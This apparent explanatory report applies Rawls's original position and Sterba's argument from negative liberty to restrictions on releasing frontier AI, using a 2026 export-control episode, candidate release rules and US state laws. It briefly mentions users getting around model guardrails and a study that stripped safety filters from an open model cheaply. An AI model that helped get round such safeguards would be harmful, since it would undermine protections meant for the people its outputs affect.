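# Can unanimous agreement behind a veil of ignorance justify restrictions on frontier AI, and who is a party to it?

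## Background on the original position and frontier AI

The original position is an imagined situation in which people agree on principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. The philosopher John Rawls introduced it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a test of fairness, under which a principle is fair if free and equal people, unable to favour themselves, would all accept it. In 1978 the philosopher James Sterba applied the test more narrowly, to the restrictions a government may place on liberty. A rule that stops a company from releasing a powerful AI system, or sets conditions on its release, is such a restriction.

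A case from June 2026 shows the problem. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the US government put both under export controls, which required the company to block foreign nationals inside and outside the country, the Free Press Journal reported. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company cut off everyone to be sure it complied, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government feared that users could get around the models' guardrails, Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day, Bove reported in *Anthropic's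 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Anthropic's chief rival, OpenAI, had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 administration-approved customers, as AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI went along with this but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to how the government was choosing who got access: "No law. No process. No oversight."

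Most of the people with something to lose had no say in the release or the ban. If the government's fear was sound, anyone in any country who relied on a vulnerable computer network was at risk, and nobody had consulted them before the release. Nobody consulted the foreign users before the ban either, and an American vote would not have included them. The original position looks useful here because it depends on what people would agree to under fair conditions, so it can at least be tried without a worldwide vote. Whether a hypothetical agreement can justify restricting anyone is a harder question.

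### Who agrees, and what they know

Older theories of the social contract mostly concerned the authority of governments. In Rawls's more general version, the parties choose principles for the "basic structure" of their society, meaning its constitution, economic system and other main institutions. In this report, a party is someone whose agreement the procedure requires, whether given in person or through a representative.

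Rawls's parties belong to a single society and are alive at the same time. He rejected an assembly of everyone who will ever live, or of everyone who could live, because he thought nobody could reason clearly from that standpoint. Each party represents a continuing line, like the head of a family who cares about at least the nearest descendants, and a separate principle of "just savings" covers what each generation owes to later ones. This may be good enough for a constitution or a tax code, but it fits AI less well because a model offered over the internet reaches people in many societies at once. Rawls's parties do not include the foreigners whom the June order shut out.

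The veil of ignorance limits what the parties know. It hides their class, wealth, intelligence and strength. They also do not know their religion, their idea of a good life, or even whether they are cautious or fond of risk by temperament. They do not know how rich or advanced their society is, or which generation they belong to. They keep general knowledge of human psychology and of how economies and governments work, and they know that goods are moderately scarce and that people make conflicting claims on them.

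The veil hides so much because people who know their own circumstances can favor principles that benefit them. Someone who knows he is rich might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and someone who knows he is poor would probably propose the opposite. A shareholder in an AI company and a hospital manager who fears cyberattacks could disagree about releases in the same way. Rawls also discusses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which two musicians, Matthew and Luke, must divide their practice evenings. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to both playing at once. Braithwaite's bargaining solution gives Matthew twenty-six evenings and Luke seventeen, only because Matthew minds the noise less and so has the stronger threat. Rawls took this as a sign that something was wrong with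 the situation from which they began bargaining.

Unanimous agreement by itself guarantees very little. In John Locke's seventeenth-century version of the social contract, people know their sex, race and property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* points out that women, and men without enough property, might then rationally give up their political rights in return for the benefits of living under a government. The result would be a state run by a small class of propertied white men, and everyone would have agreed to it.

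Behind the veil of ignorance, nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows which terms would be better for them. The same arguments persuade everyone, so Rawls can reach a unanimous result by working out what one party, picked at random, would choose. He says that if the parties had full information, requiring unanimity would settle only a few obvious cases.

Rawls lifts the veil of ignorance in stages, which complicates applying the procedure to AI. The parties first choose principles. At the constitutional and legislative stages that follow, they learn general facts about their society, such as its resources and level of development, but still know nothing about themselves. Only the judges, officials and citizens who apply the finished rules know all the facts. A law on AI releases belongs to the legislative stage, because parties at the first stage do not know whether their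 society has computers and could hardly assess such a law. The veil must therefore be thinner for this purpose than in the original position, though how much thinner is open to argument.

### Why the parties look after themselves

Rawls describes the parties as "mutually disinterested". They try to advance their own aims as far as they can and take no interest in anyone else's. They are not spiteful or envious of people who end up with more. Readers have often mistaken this for a theory of selfishness.

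The assumption that the parties are self-interested is a simplifying device. The aims a party protects need not be selfish, and may turn out to be a religious vocation or the welfare of other people. A self-interested person who might turn out to be anybody also has to take everybody's position seriously, so ignorance has much of the effect that goodwill would otherwise have. Rawls could have given the parties benevolence and full knowledge instead, but he thought this would produce no definite answer, because one would first have to say how strong their benevolence was and then weigh an unmanageable number of details.

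Since the parties do not know their own aims, Rawls has them choose by "primary goods", which are useful whatever one's plans are: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. The parties prefer more of these to less.

### What an imagined agreement can show

A hypothetical agreement is one that people would make under stated conditions, whether or not they have made it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that such an agreement binds nobody. Even if I would have sold you my house last year if you had asked, you don't own it now.

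Rawls uses the agreement to work out what follows from restrictions on argument that we already accept, not to create an obligation the way a signature does. Each condition on the parties stands for one of these restrictions, for instance that being rich is no reason for a principle that favours the rich. If the situation is fair and the parties take account of everything relevant, whatever they choose is fair too. Someone who accepts the conditions is committed to the result, but someone who has good grounds to reject a condition can reject the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics who reject one or more of the conditions, including those who think the parties should care about one another and those who hold that people have property rights before any society exists.

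Rawls also tests the original position by comparing the principles chosen in it with judgments in which we have great confidence, such as that religious intolerance is unjust. If they conflict, we revise either the description of the original position or the judgment, going back and forth until the principles and judgments agree. He calls this end state "reflective equilibrium" and does not claim that it is permanent.

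In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that it may sometimes be right to coerce people for a goal they would pursue if they were better informed, but that it is quite another thing to tell them they have therefore chosen it and are not being coerced. The original position avoids this danger as long as it serves only to show that a rule is fair. But Rawls also writes that a society which meets his principles comes as close as any society can to a voluntary scheme, and that its members' obligations are in a sense self-imposed. A user in Lagos or Lyon who had just lost access to a model might reasonably doubt that the restriction was self-imposed.

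### Rawls's two principles

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, as extensive as all can have together. These include the vote, freedom of speech and assembly, freedom of conscience, freedom from assault and arbitrary arrest, and the right to hold personal property. The second allows inequalities of wealth and power only if they work to the greatest benefit of those who have least, within the limits of just savings, and only if the better positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

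The first principle takes priority. Under reasonably favourable conditions, a government may not trade basic liberties for economic gain and may limit them only to protect basic liberties. The argument for this priority rests partly on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

How far Rawls's principles allow the state to restrict AI depends largely on what counts as a basic liberty. His list excludes the right to own means of production and freedom of contract in its laissez-faire sense. If selling access to a model is an ordinary business activity, the priority of liberty does not protect it, and the state may regulate it for the general good. If publishing a model is a form of speech, the state needs a much stronger case, like the one Rawls requires for limiting freedom of conscience. He lets the government limit that freedom for the sake of public order only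 when damage is reasonably certain or imminent, on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept. The June order would have been hard to justify by that standard. AsiaOne reported that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the order had a factual basis.

### Negative liberty

The liberty at issue here is negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people with what one wants to do or is able to do. Berlin, who popularized the term, distinguishes interference from inability. A person who cannot jump ten feet into the air is not unfree. Similarly, a programmer who lacks the talent to build an advanced AI model has lost no negative liberty, but a company that the state forbids to release one has. Poverty is more contested, and Berlin holds that whether it makes people unfree depends on whether other people's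 arrangements keep them poor.

No society can leave negative liberty unlimited, because people would be free to interfere with each other, and the strong would suppress the weak. Berlin quotes the saying that "freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". Even the classical defenders of liberty wanted law to limit it, partly to protect security or justice and partly to protect liberty itself. They also held that the state must leave some minimum of liberty alone, but they disagreed about where the boundary lies. From here on, a *restriction* means a state-backed rule that limits someone's negative liberty.

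How far a government interferes with people is separate from who controls it. A tolerant despot might leave subjects more negative liberty than a democracy does. Both issues came up in June. Anthropic's users had lost something they had been free to do, and Trahan objected to how officials made the decision. A fair procedure for choosing restrictions would have to answer the complaint about lost freedom, but it might not answer Trahan's.

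### Frontier AI, deployment and open weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term comes from a July 2023 white paper. Anderljung and Korinek, who co-wrote it, add a further condition in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), which is that a model could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, for example by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. The first definition suits this report better because the parties should weigh how dangerous a model is, and a definition that settles this in advance would bias their choice. Lawmakers needed something they could measure, so they at first used the amount of computation that goes into training, with thresholds of 10^26 operations in a 2023 US executive order and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. Anderljung and Korinek acknowledge that computation is only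 a rough guide to capability, and capability only a rough guide to risk.

Deployment means making a system available for use. A company can deploy a model to its own staff, or sell access to it while keeping the model on computers it controls. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter this open-weight model.

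These forms differ most in whether the developer can later withdraw a model. Anthropic could withdraw two models worldwide in June because customers used them through its service. If it had published the weights, copies would have stayed in use whatever the government ordered. Safeguards are also easier to remove when people have their own copy of a model. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Anderljung and Korinek nevertheless regarded open publication of less advanced models as a public good, and the spread of AI as generally good.

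The events of June also show why the choice is hard. Mythos 5 is good at finding flaws in software, which can help a criminal break into a power company's network or help the company find the flaw first. On 26 June, when the government began to relax its ban, it allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use the model, so officials evidently saw harm in withholding it as well as danger in releasing it. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, but acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools.

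### The steps of the procedure

Applied to rules on releasing frontier AI, the procedure runs in this order:

1. Write down the candidate restrictions, including the option of having none, and say what happens if the parties do not agree.
2. Settle who is a party. This starts with people alive now, foreigners and those who refuse to take part among them, and goes on to future generations and to people who will exist only if the choice goes one way.
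3. Settle what the parties know about AI, about their society and about themselves.
4. Work out which restriction they would choose.
5. Test the result against firm moral judgments, and against what real people choose when someone puts them in a similar position.

Sterba had a good deal less to settle at the second step, and his version is the place to start.

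## How Sterba used unanimous agreement to choose restrictions on liberty

The parties to Sterba's agreement were the members of a single society, and he wrote mainly for libertarians. Libertarians want a minimal or "night-watchman" state, which protects people from force, fraud and theft, enforces their contracts, and does nothing else. Sterba accepted their ideal of negative liberty, the freedom to be left alone, and argued that it leads to a welfare state. Critics of libertarianism usually argue instead that there is more to freedom than being left alone. Sterba first made his case in "Neo-Libertarianism", a short article in the *American Philosophical Quarterly* in 1978, and was still defending versions of it in 2015.

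### The argument of 1978

Going by the summary that Sterba (1986) gave in *Recent Work on Alternative Conceptions of Justice*, and by passages that other writers have quoted, the argument runs like this:

1. Everyone should have as much negative liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for everyone else.
2. People's wants conflict, so no society can guarantee everyone complete liberty.
3. Every society therefore has to restrict some liberties to protect others, and it needs a morally defensible way of choosing which.
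4. A defensible way is to choose the restrictions that people would unanimously agree to if "everyone's particular interests receive a fair hearing". Rawls's original position provides the hearing.
5. People choosing in this way would secure a "relatively high minimum of liberty" for each person.
6. A night-watchman state does not provide that minimum, so the ideal of negative liberty requires a larger government.

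Libertarians already accept step 1, and steps 2 and 3 are hard to deny, since even a night-watchman state stops thieves from doing what they want. Most of the disagreement is about steps 4 and 5. Sterba meant the unanimous agreement people would reach behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. If he had required actual people to agree unanimously, any thief could veto the law against theft.

Sterba uses a conflict between rich and poor to explain what a "minimum of liberty" is and why a night-watchman state would fail to provide one. Suppose that some people have more than they need while others cannot feed themselves, and that nobody in either group did anything wrong to get there. Sterba argues that both groups have a liberty at stake, although libertarians usually describe the poor as having only a need. The rich could be free to spend their surplus on luxuries, or the poor could be free to take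 what they need to eat from that surplus.

Both of these are negative liberties. The poor in the example ask only that nobody stop them from taking food, not that anyone give it to them. A guard who turns a hungry man away from a full barn interferes with him just as a thief interferes with the barn's owner. The law cannot protect both liberties at once. Someone who did not know which group she belonged to would choose to protect the liberty of the poor, because going without a luxury is much better than starving. The night-watchman state instead protects the owner's liberty by sending the police to help him.

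The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson has been Sterba's most persistent opponent. In *Are Liberty and Equality Compatible?* (2010), which the two wrote as a debate, Sterba adds that the negative right to take what one needs gives rise to a positive right to welfare. The rich would presumably rather pay taxes for welfare than have hungry people take what they need.

How much liberty a restriction takes away depends on how liberty is defined. Sterba prefers a broad definition, in which you have liberty when nobody stops you from doing what you are able to do. A ban on performing Beethoven's Fifth Symphony then restricts even people who have no wish to hear it, which it would not do if liberty meant only that nobody stops you from doing what you want. By Sterba's standard, the June export controls took some liberty even from foreigners who had never thought of using Claude. To avoid assuming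 anything that libertarians reject, Sterba counts only acts, not failures to act, as constraints. Blocking someone's way to food therefore restricts his liberty in a way that failing to feed him does not.

The resulting right is fairly narrow. Vallentyne's *Equal Negative Liberty and Welfare Rights* describes it as covering only people who cannot meet their basic needs without taking from others, and they may take only from those who do not need the resources for their own basic needs. In *Libertarianism on the Brink* (2015), Sterba adds that the needy must first have done everything they reasonably can to support themselves. He also sets aside "lifeboat cases", in which there is not enough for everyone, because he thinks the simpler conflict between need and luxury must be resolved first.

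### How high the minimum should be

Rawls thought the parties would choose his second principle, which sets the minimum as high as possible, but Sterba thinks they would guarantee only basic needs. Under his Needs and Agreement Principle, whatever people end up with through voluntary agreement and private acquisition is justified, as long as everyone is guaranteed enough social goods to cover the normal cost of basic needs in their own society.

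Sterba argues for the lower minimum by imagining two groups. The Free-Riders are content with having their basic needs met and would rather do other things than contribute to society to get more. The Hard-Toilers contribute as much as they can to get the largest share open to them. With Rawls's higher minimum, the Hard-Toilers end up paying for benefits that the Free-Riders could have earned. A party who turned out to be a Free-Rider could make up for a low minimum by going to work, but a Hard-Toiler already working as hard as possible could not make up for the cost of a high one. The parties would therefore side with the Hard-Toilers once everyone's basic needs are secure. They could not dismiss the problem as unrealistic, since assuming that everyone is always willing to support themselves would be less realistic.

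Sterba considers two replies that Rawls might make. The first is that the Free-Riders may just value leisure more than the Hard-Toilers do. Sterba answers that this preference does not entitle the Free-Riders to benefit at the Hard-Toilers' expense, any more than envy entitles people to benefit at the expense of those who are legitimately better off. The second, an objection Rawls had made in another context, is that the lower minimum favours the fortunate twice, because people with natural talents would also get a larger income. Sterba thinks this counts one advantage as two, because a talent that brings its owner no social benefit is hardly an advantage.

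The argument is weaker for people who can work only a little or not at all. They could not make up for a low minimum by working, and a party behind the veil might turn out to be one of them. Sterba guarantees their basic needs, but the existence of Free-Riders is no reason to guarantee them nothing more.

Selling access to an AI model is a voluntary agreement, so under the Needs and Agreement Principle the state would restrict it only if it threatened somebody's basic needs. Rawls's principles allow more regulation.

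### Why Sterba changed the test

An obvious weakness of the 1978 argument is that step 4 relies on Rawls's idea of fairness, which many libertarians reject. They may think it fair for people to keep what they have made, and see no reason to choose rules as if they didn't know who had made it. Sterba acknowledged that libertarians and liberals dispute what fairness is. In 1980 he replaced fairness with what each party to a dispute could accept as reasonable, and in 1985 he turned to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which he considered even more fundamental.

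Philosophers usually take this principle to mean that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Sterba's version also excuses people from sacrifices too great to reasonably ask of them. In *Doing the right thing for the wrong reasons*, Ottonelli (2013) illustrates this with a man in a hospital bed who has most of his bones broken and an appointment in an hour. He might just manage to crawl there, but he has no duty to.

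Under this principle, the poor are able to leave the surplus alone, but in the extreme case they would starve, which is too much to ask. They may well put up with a system that demands it, because resisting could bring something worse, but nobody could blame them for trying to get round the rules. It isn't unreasonable to ask the rich to give up some of their luxuries, even if they don't want to.

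Later, Sterba put more weight on not begging the question, which means not assuming what the other side disputes. His *Précis From Rationality to Equality* (2013) uses this standard first against egoism and then in the argument about liberty. He starts from libertarianism because it appears to enforce the least morality of any view, so if even libertarians have to accept a right to welfare, everyone else should find it easier to accept one. He then extends the right to distant peoples and future generations.

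The later tests compare the sacrifices of people who know whether they are rich or poor, so nobody has to imagine a unanimous agreement behind a veil of ignorance. Sterba still used the original position in the 1986 article to defend the Needs and Agreement Principle against Rawls, but he stopped relying on it to persuade people who do not share Rawls's idea of fairness. An AI company that does not share that idea could likewise object to a restriction it would supposedly have accepted behind the veil.

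### Whether liberty alone supports the conclusion

Vallentyne tests Sterba's claim with two rules for land that nobody owns yet. Under the first, whoever claims a piece of land first owns it outright. The second adds that people who cannot otherwise meet their basic needs may use the land, as long as the owner keeps enough to meet his own. Outright ownership gives owners more liberty, the exception gives the needy more, and neither rule clearly provides more liberty in total. Sterba is therefore right that negative liberty is compatible with a right to welfare, and Narveson is wrong to deny it. But negative liberty does not require such a right.

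Sterba completes his argument with the principle that "ought implies can". Vallentyne is sceptical of Sterba's version of the principle, which Sterba concedes is "morally loaded". Vallentyne would rather argue directly about how people come to own natural resources. He favours something like a rule that lets people claim land if they leave others an equally valuable share or compensate them. But he thinks Sterba's rule, which makes an exception for need, is more likely to be correct than outright ownership.

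Long (2016), in *Comment on Narveson/Sterba Exchange*, makes a similar objection. If the freedom of the poor to take from the rich is a negative liberty, then so is the freedom of the rich to take from the poor, which Sterba does not want to defend. Liberty alone gives no reason to favour one over the other, and "ought implies can" does not settle the matter without a further view about which sacrifices are unreasonable to demand. Whether a sacrifice is unreasonable depends on the situation. It is unreasonable to demand that someone starve rather than steal a loaf of bread, but reasonable to demand that she starve rather than kill and eat her neighbour.

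Ottonelli grants for the sake of argument that Sterba's reasoning is sound, and asks whether it could justify a law to all the citizens who must obey it. She doubts this because Sterba starts from a libertarian ideal that most egalitarians do not hold, so his argument gives people who are not libertarians no reason to accept its conclusion. Sterba could drop the ideal and rely on "ought implies can" alone, but to say which sacrifices are too great, he would then need some account of which goods matter most, like Rawls's list of primary goods. Ottonelli also disputes that libertarianism is the least demanding morality, since by Sterba's own reasoning it demands an enormous sacrifice from the poor.

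Sterba answered in *Responses to Lippert-Rasmussen and Ottonelli* (2013) that he only needs libertarianism to *purport* to be the least demanding view. In an earlier book, he had derived the same practical requirements from five conceptions of justice, including socialist and feminist ones, so people with different values could accept them for their own reasons. As for which goods matter most, he argued that libertarians and their opponents arrive at the same requirements once they add empirical premises that libertarians cannot reject.

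That last answer is more convincing for food than for AI. Nearly everyone ranks eating above luxuries, so the facts about who is hungry can settle a good deal. But facts alone won't settle whether a medical researcher's access to a model matters more than a small increase in the risk of cyberattacks. The critics seem right that negative liberty supports Sterba's conclusion only when combined with another moral premise. In the 1978 version, Sterba at least took this premise openly from Rawls.

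### Who harms whom first

In *Sterba on Liberty and Welfarism* (2015), Narveson argues that a duty not to harm people does not imply a duty to help them, and that Sterba's case depends on equivocation. On Narveson's view, rich people who keep their surplus are merely not helping the poor, while poor people who take it are harming the rich. Sterba replies that physically preventing someone from taking food they need is an act that harms them, not a failure to help.

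According to Sterba, Narveson gave some ground at a conference session on their book. He allowed that harm goes both ways as long as nobody has established any property rights, but maintained that the poor are the first to do harm. Sterba then went through the possibilities:

- If the poor take the surplus, they leave the rich worse off and are the first to do harm.
- If the rich use it up on luxuries, they leave the poor worse off and are the first to do harm.
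- If the rich stop the poor from taking it, they can say they acted pre-emptively, to prevent a harm to themselves.
- If the poor stop the rich from using it, they can say exactly the same.

Either side can be described as the first to do harm, so who did harm first cannot decide who should give way. Sterba concludes that one has to compare the harms, and that going without a meal one needs is worse than going without a luxury. He complains that Narveson, in his published reply, left out the concession and returned to the earlier view.

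Narveson also argued that the rich act in self-defence, since they took their possessions from nobody. Sterba answered that defending something is legitimate only if one has a right to it, and neither side may assume such a right in an argument about which property rights people should have. Narveson cited the deer parks of the British nobility and said that people who keep land for pleasure harm no one. Sterba replied that the English commoners whom the nobles kept from hunting there would have disagreed.

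In the end, Narveson attributed his disagreement with Sterba to one point, that Sterba treats it as irrelevant who made the goods. Long makes much the same complaint. In his view, libertarians side with producers against non-producers, whichever of them is rich. He also believes that most real conflicts are between poor producers and rich non-producers, because governments protect the rich from competition, so a rule favouring producers would usually help the poor. Even where it did not, he thinks everyone would gain from predictable rules.

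Sterba had already told Narveson that production does matter. He holds that someone who produces just enough for a decent life for her family may keep it, even if another person's basic needs go unmet, but he treats a surplus differently. He imagines Talented Tina, who makes some extra sandwiches, and Hungry Harry, who could meet his basic needs with them. When Tina stops Harry from taking the sandwiches, he is no worse off than before she made them, but he is worse off than he was after she made them and before she stopped him. In a second version, Tina discovers a cure for cancer and arbitrarily refuses to give it to Harry, who is dying of the disease. Sterba expects readers to agree that Harry could use coercion to get it.

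Whether Tina harms Harry in the sandwich case depends on which moment we compare his situation to, and Sterba doesn't show that he picked the right one. A libertarian could insist on comparing it to Harry's situation before the sandwiches existed. The cancer example is more persuasive, but that may be because Tina's refusal is arbitrary.

### From taking a surplus to imposing a risk

Releasing an AI model can also bring liberties into conflict. The developer wants to be free to release it, and customers want to be free to use it. Other people want to be free from interference, including by criminals who might use the model to break into their bank or hospital. The law cannot give all of them everything they want, so the first three steps of the 1978 argument carry over easily.

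Sterba's point about first harm also applies to frontier AI. A government that blocks a release acts before the model has hurt anyone, so the developer can accuse the government of doing the first harm, and the government can answer that it acted pre-emptively. Comparing the harms is more promising than arguing about who did harm first.

Sterba's case about the surplus, applied directly to AI, mostly supports access to a model. A company whose model finds flaws in software is in much the same position as Tina. A hospital that cannot protect its patients' records and equipment without the model resembles Harry, and a state that bars the hospital from using it interferes with people's attempt to meet a basic need. This reasoning could give the hospital a claim to use the model, but it doesn't give anyone a right to protection from the model's release.

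A right of that kind needs a new premise about risk. The guard at the barn door certainly and directly stops the hungry man from eating, whereas releasing a model may harm nobody, and any harm that follows will often come from somebody else's misuse. Vallentyne counts only physical interference with a person's body, or the threat of it, as interference. He doubts that someone who takes your stored apple while you are away has interfered with you in this sense. By that standard, publishing a model's weights interferes with nobody, though an attacker who used the model to shut down a patient's ventilator would probably be interfering with the patient.

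Sterba's own account of harmful acts doesn't quite fit the release of a model either. He says an act of commission creates a condition sufficient to produce the harm, as when someone poisons another person's food. Releasing a model is an act, but it isn't sufficient for a cyberattack, because an attacker still has to carry out the attack.

Long gives an example that partly closes the gap. A driver heading towards a pedestrian has to brake or steer away, even though the pedestrian's right not to be run over is purely negative. Similarly, a negative right could require a developer to test a model or add safeguards before releasing it. But the driver knows he will hit the pedestrian unless he acts, while the developer may know only that someone might misuse the model.

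The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick comes closer to addressing the problem of risk. As Sterba recounts, Nozick imagines people without a state who hire agencies to protect their rights. One agency becomes dominant and wants to stop non-clients from enforcing their own rights by unreliable methods that might punish the innocent. Nozick lets the agency prohibit some of these methods, partly because they cause general fear, provided it compensates the non-clients.

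Robert Holmes and Jeffrey Paul objected that it makes no sense for the agency to prohibit outsiders' risky methods and then compensate them. If the methods violate rights, the agency owes nothing for prohibiting them, and if they don't, it may not prohibit them. Sterba defends Nozick by treating the prohibition as a prima facie violation of the outsiders' rights that compensation makes acceptable all things considered. On this view, a libertarian could let the state block a release that is only risky, but might expect it to compensate the developer. Sterba did not apply his own principle to risks in this way, and Nozick's conditions do not specify how probable a harm has to be.

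"Ought implies can" is clear only at the extremes. It is normally reasonable to ask a developer to wait a few weeks for a safety test, and unreasonable to ask a town to accept an even chance of losing its water supply. But people impose small risks of death on each other whenever they drive, and few would call that unreasonable. The releases that governments argue about probably fall between the extremes. Applying the principle to them requires a premise about how to weigh a small chance of a terrible loss against a large chance of a moderate benefit.

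Some releases also look like the lifeboat cases that Sterba put off. A model might help attackers shut down one hospital while helping another keep its systems running, so that basic needs are at stake on both sides. "Ought implies can" is little use here, because it would be unreasonable to ask either hospital's patients to make the sacrifice. The unanimous agreement of 1978 might work better, because people who do not know which hospital they will depend on can still compare the chances of each outcome, if the veil lets them know those chances, and settle on one rule for both. They would need to know exactly which rules were on offer and what would happen if they failed to agree.

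## Writing down the candidate restrictions and the default

Sterba let his parties choose restrictions on liberty directly, whereas Rawls's parties choose only principles and leave laws to later stages of what he calls the four-stage sequence. The original position is the first stage. The second is a constitutional convention, guided mainly by his first principle, and the third is a legislature, guided mainly by his second. Judges and officials apply the laws in the fourth. A rule on AI releases belongs to the legislature, where the parties know about their society but not about themselves.

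Iason Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Rawls mentions technology only three times in *A Theory of Justice*, and that the parties in the original position do not know how much technology their society has. As far as they know, its most advanced machine could be the steam engine, so the most they could choose is a general principle about the risks people may impose on each other.

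The constitution may already limit the legislators' options. If it protects the publication of a model's weights as speech, they cannot ban publication just because a ban would do more good. Gabriel quotes Rawls's remark that it may be impossible to specify the basic liberties completely without knowing a society's social, economic and technological circumstances, and suggests that AI may be a reason to add a right to privacy. By the same reasoning, delegates at the convention would want to know how dangerous published weights can be before deciding whether to protect publication.

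Choosing at the legislative stage makes agreement harder. Rawls expects reasonable people to disagree about social and economic policy, because the answer often depends on disputed theories of how economies and governments work. Experts disagree at least as much about the dangers of AI. When several laws fit his principles of justice, Rawls regards them as equally just. The procedure tried here gives the parties the knowledge of Rawls's legislators but requires the unanimity that Sterba wanted, so it could end with two acceptable rules and no reason to prefer either.

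### Three rules

Rawls gives his parties a short list of principles to choose from and admits that a better one might be missing. The list of rules here has the same defect:

- Rule A: no special restriction. Developers release frontier models when they like, and only ordinary law applies, such as the law against hacking.
- Rule B: release only after an independent test, in stages that can be reversed.
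- Rule C: no release until there is scientific agreement on safety and strong public support.

All three concern release outside the company. A developer's use of its own model has risks too, but they would need another list.

Rule A adds no restrictions to those in ordinary law. It lets developers keep some freedom to release their models, and customers some freedom to use them, that they would otherwise lose. The people who suffer under it are those an attacker harms with a model's help. The attack is already illegal, but the law is usually enforced only afterwards, and an attacker in another country may never be tried.

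Under Rule B, developers may not release a model untested or to everyone at once, and customers outside the first stage have to wait. Who gets into the first stage then matters a lot, as it did in June, when OpenAI could serve only about 20 approved customers. Without Rule B, people at risk lose the chance that somebody will find a fault while the developer can still withdraw the model. Gabriel argues for part of this rule from Rawls's requirement that citizens be able to know and accept how their institutions work. He infers that developers have a duty to test certain systems before deployment and to explain in plain language how they perform. But he means systems that help run major institutions, such as those that advise on bail or welfare claims, and he does not say the tester must be independent.

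Rule C limits the same people as Rule B, but for longer and possibly permanently. It also keeps a model from people who badly need it, such as a hospital looking for security flaws in its own network. Without Rule C, the burden falls on people harmed by a danger the testers missed. A test can only find what somebody thought to test for, so Rule B does little for these people unless the harm shows up at an early stage.

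### How existing laws compare

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three are much closer to Rule A than to Rule B.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53's main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When the developer deploys a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. The law appears to let a company report that no outsider tested the model. The developer can publish the summary on the day of release, and nobody has to approve the model.

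A large developer can bind itself more tightly through its own framework, because the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. A company that promised in its framework to release nothing without an independent test would put itself under something like the first half of Rule B. But it could still amend the framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

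New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Fines for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also bars large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles Rule B, but a company can file a valid statement for an untested model, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

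Illinois went further and became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the Act, which include following its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. The Act doesn't require an audit before a model is released.

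The New York and Illinois laws also define danger more narrowly than the parties might. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs a model step by step through a hospital's network would not count, although misuse of roughly that kind worried the government in June.

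Rule C has no counterpart in these laws. Its two conditions come from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry among the early signatories. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

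Rule C sets the same conditions as the statement, but for releasing frontier models rather than building superintelligence. The statement would stop a company from building superintelligence, even in secret, but wouldn't restrict the release of ordinary frontier models. Rule C would let a company build anything but not release any frontier model. Someone could sign the statement and reject Rule C because they think present models are useful and the real danger is in what companies are trying to build next. Rule C is also as vague as the statement, since it doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or whose public has to be in favour.

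### A release that nobody can undo

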